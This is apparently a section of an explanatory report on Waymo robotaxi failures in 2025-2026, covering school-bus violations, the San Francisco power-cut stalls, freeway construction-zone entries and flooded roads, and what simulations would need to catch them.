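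One violation after the fix had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

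A simulation could reveal this failure only if it included remote workers who sometimes give wrong answers as well as the driving software, and if the critic judged how the car responded to those answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

By late January, the district had counted 23 violations according to Education Week (2026), and at least 24 according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Four or five of these occurred in the nearly ten weeks after the fix, compared with 19 in about twelve weeks before it. School holidays explain part of the fall, but the figures support Waymo's statement that its performance had improved, although violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that NTSB later added a violation from 25 March to its investigation.

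In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The period after the update was much longer and the fleet was growing, so this doesn't mean that the cars got worse.

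Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA says most of the incidents came after the fix, so if the total includes all 19 of Austin's earlier violations, it must also include at least 20 later ones, many more than the district had reported by January.

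Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

The district also objected to Waymo's response. It asked the company to stop driving while buses were running, and Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every ticket on time, so it knew about the violations. He added that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A software update can correct a whole fleet at once, but until then a ticket for one car does not change how the others drive.

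### Why few injuries and repeated violations can both be true

Waymo has responded to reports of the violations by citing its injury record. It told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers would. It also says that none of the school-bus events led to a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week.

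All of this can be true while the cars keep breaking the rule. Passing a stopped bus injures someone only if a child steps out at that moment and the car can't avoid the child. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, 24 passes would add an average of 0.024 injuries to a record of 183 injury crashes. Few parents would accept that risk, but the increase would be too small to detect in Waymo's crash rate.

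The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were safe, because the true risk could still be as high as 12% per pass after 24 passes without a collision. Waymo's crash rate can also fall while violations continue. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes per million miles are falling, although accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

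Waymo also says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. By its account, human drivers in the Austin district used to commit more than 10,000 of these violations a year. At the pace of autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would have committed about 55 in a 36-week school year. That would be a lower rate than people's only if Waymo's cars made up more than about 1 in 180 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Waymo has not published that share, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

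### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

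CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles. The full number may be higher. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a Waymo lawyer refused to disclose how many cars had stalled and called the figure a trade secret.

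Judged one crossing at a time, the cars did well, with fewer than one reported stop per 100 dark signals. The trouble came from many cars needing help at once. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The following invented figures show how a queue could form:

- **Large power cut:** 40 cars a minute reach dark lights, half of them ask for confirmation, and each request takes 4 minutes. Answering them all would take 80 workers. With 70, the queue grows by 2.5 cars a minute and reaches 60 after 24 minutes.
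- **Small power cut:** a tenth as many cars reach dark lights. Eight workers are enough, and no lasting queue forms.

A simulation of one car running the same software would miss the problem because a remote worker would answer its request at once. To find it, the simulator would have to include the whole fleet, the remote workers and the other traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the company treats each car separately.

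Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller power cuts, so it had some evidence about how its cars handle traffic lights without power. It has not disclosed whether it simulated a citywide power cut. Its approval criteria include target rates for stranded cars, but an average can stay low even when many cars are stranded in one afternoon. Over 100 million miles, 63 stranded cars come to less than one per million miles.

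The problem appeared on the road within hours. Three days later, Waymo announced that it was giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It didn't describe any simulated tests of this change, and only another large power cut would fully test it on the road.

The mobile network also failed, according to CBS News, so some cars lost contact with Waymo. More remote workers would shorten a queue of requests, but they could not help a car without a connection. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations, and Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

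Stalled Waymo cars were also involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The holiday stalls may have had a different cause from the power-cut failure, so they do not show that the repair for that failure was ineffective.

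### Construction zones on freeways

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped driving on freeways that month and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began updating them on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026) and returned to freeways in July.

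The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

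Waymo replied that the Route 101 events involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The dates suggest that the 16 reported entries into construction zones were not independent, since 15 of them happened on three days. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may still get it right, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. This clustering also makes the failure rate harder to estimate. With 16 independent events, the true rate could be from 43% lower to 62% higher than the observed one. If each date counts as one event, there are only four, and the range widens to between 73% lower and 156% higher.

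Waymo told NHTSA that, in the construction-zone entries before the recall, the software may have either given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the zone. In the first case, one sensible aim overrode another, as with the school buses. A critic could catch this with a rule that ranks the two aims. In the second case, a critic that relied on the car's own perception of its surroundings would miss the zone too.

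NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the Phoenix construction zones as planned in advance, so Waymo could have foreseen the need to simulate them. Waymo has not disclosed whether it simulated them before April, or which tests the June update passed. Its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, one day after the second group, so road driving revealed the problem quickly.

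According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. The DMV will keep the freeway ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

### Flooded roads

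Waymo could simulate a flooded street before its cars had trouble with one. Its February 2026 announcement of the Waymo World Model included a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit on 20 April. Waymo later recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because its software had led some of them into standing water.

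The announcement does not show that Waymo had tested its driver in floods, because a demonstration scene is not a test with a pass mark. Such a test would also be hard to score. The critic would have to determine whether the car could drive through safely, which depends on the water's depth, and camera images often do not show how deep the water is.

Waymo first tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April, while the company was still developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The temporary measures restricted when and where the cars drove, so they could work only if Waymo knew in advance where water would collect. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Better flood simulations could help Waymo develop the permanent remedy, but they would not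 identify which streets were about to flood.

### Other operators

There is much less public evidence about other companies' failures in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. An open investigation does not establish a fault or show what Tesla had tested.

In an older case with more serious consequences, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Regulators revoked the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations. To catch the dragging, a simulation would have to continue after the impact, and the critic would need a requirement that the car stay still until someone has checked that it is safe to move.
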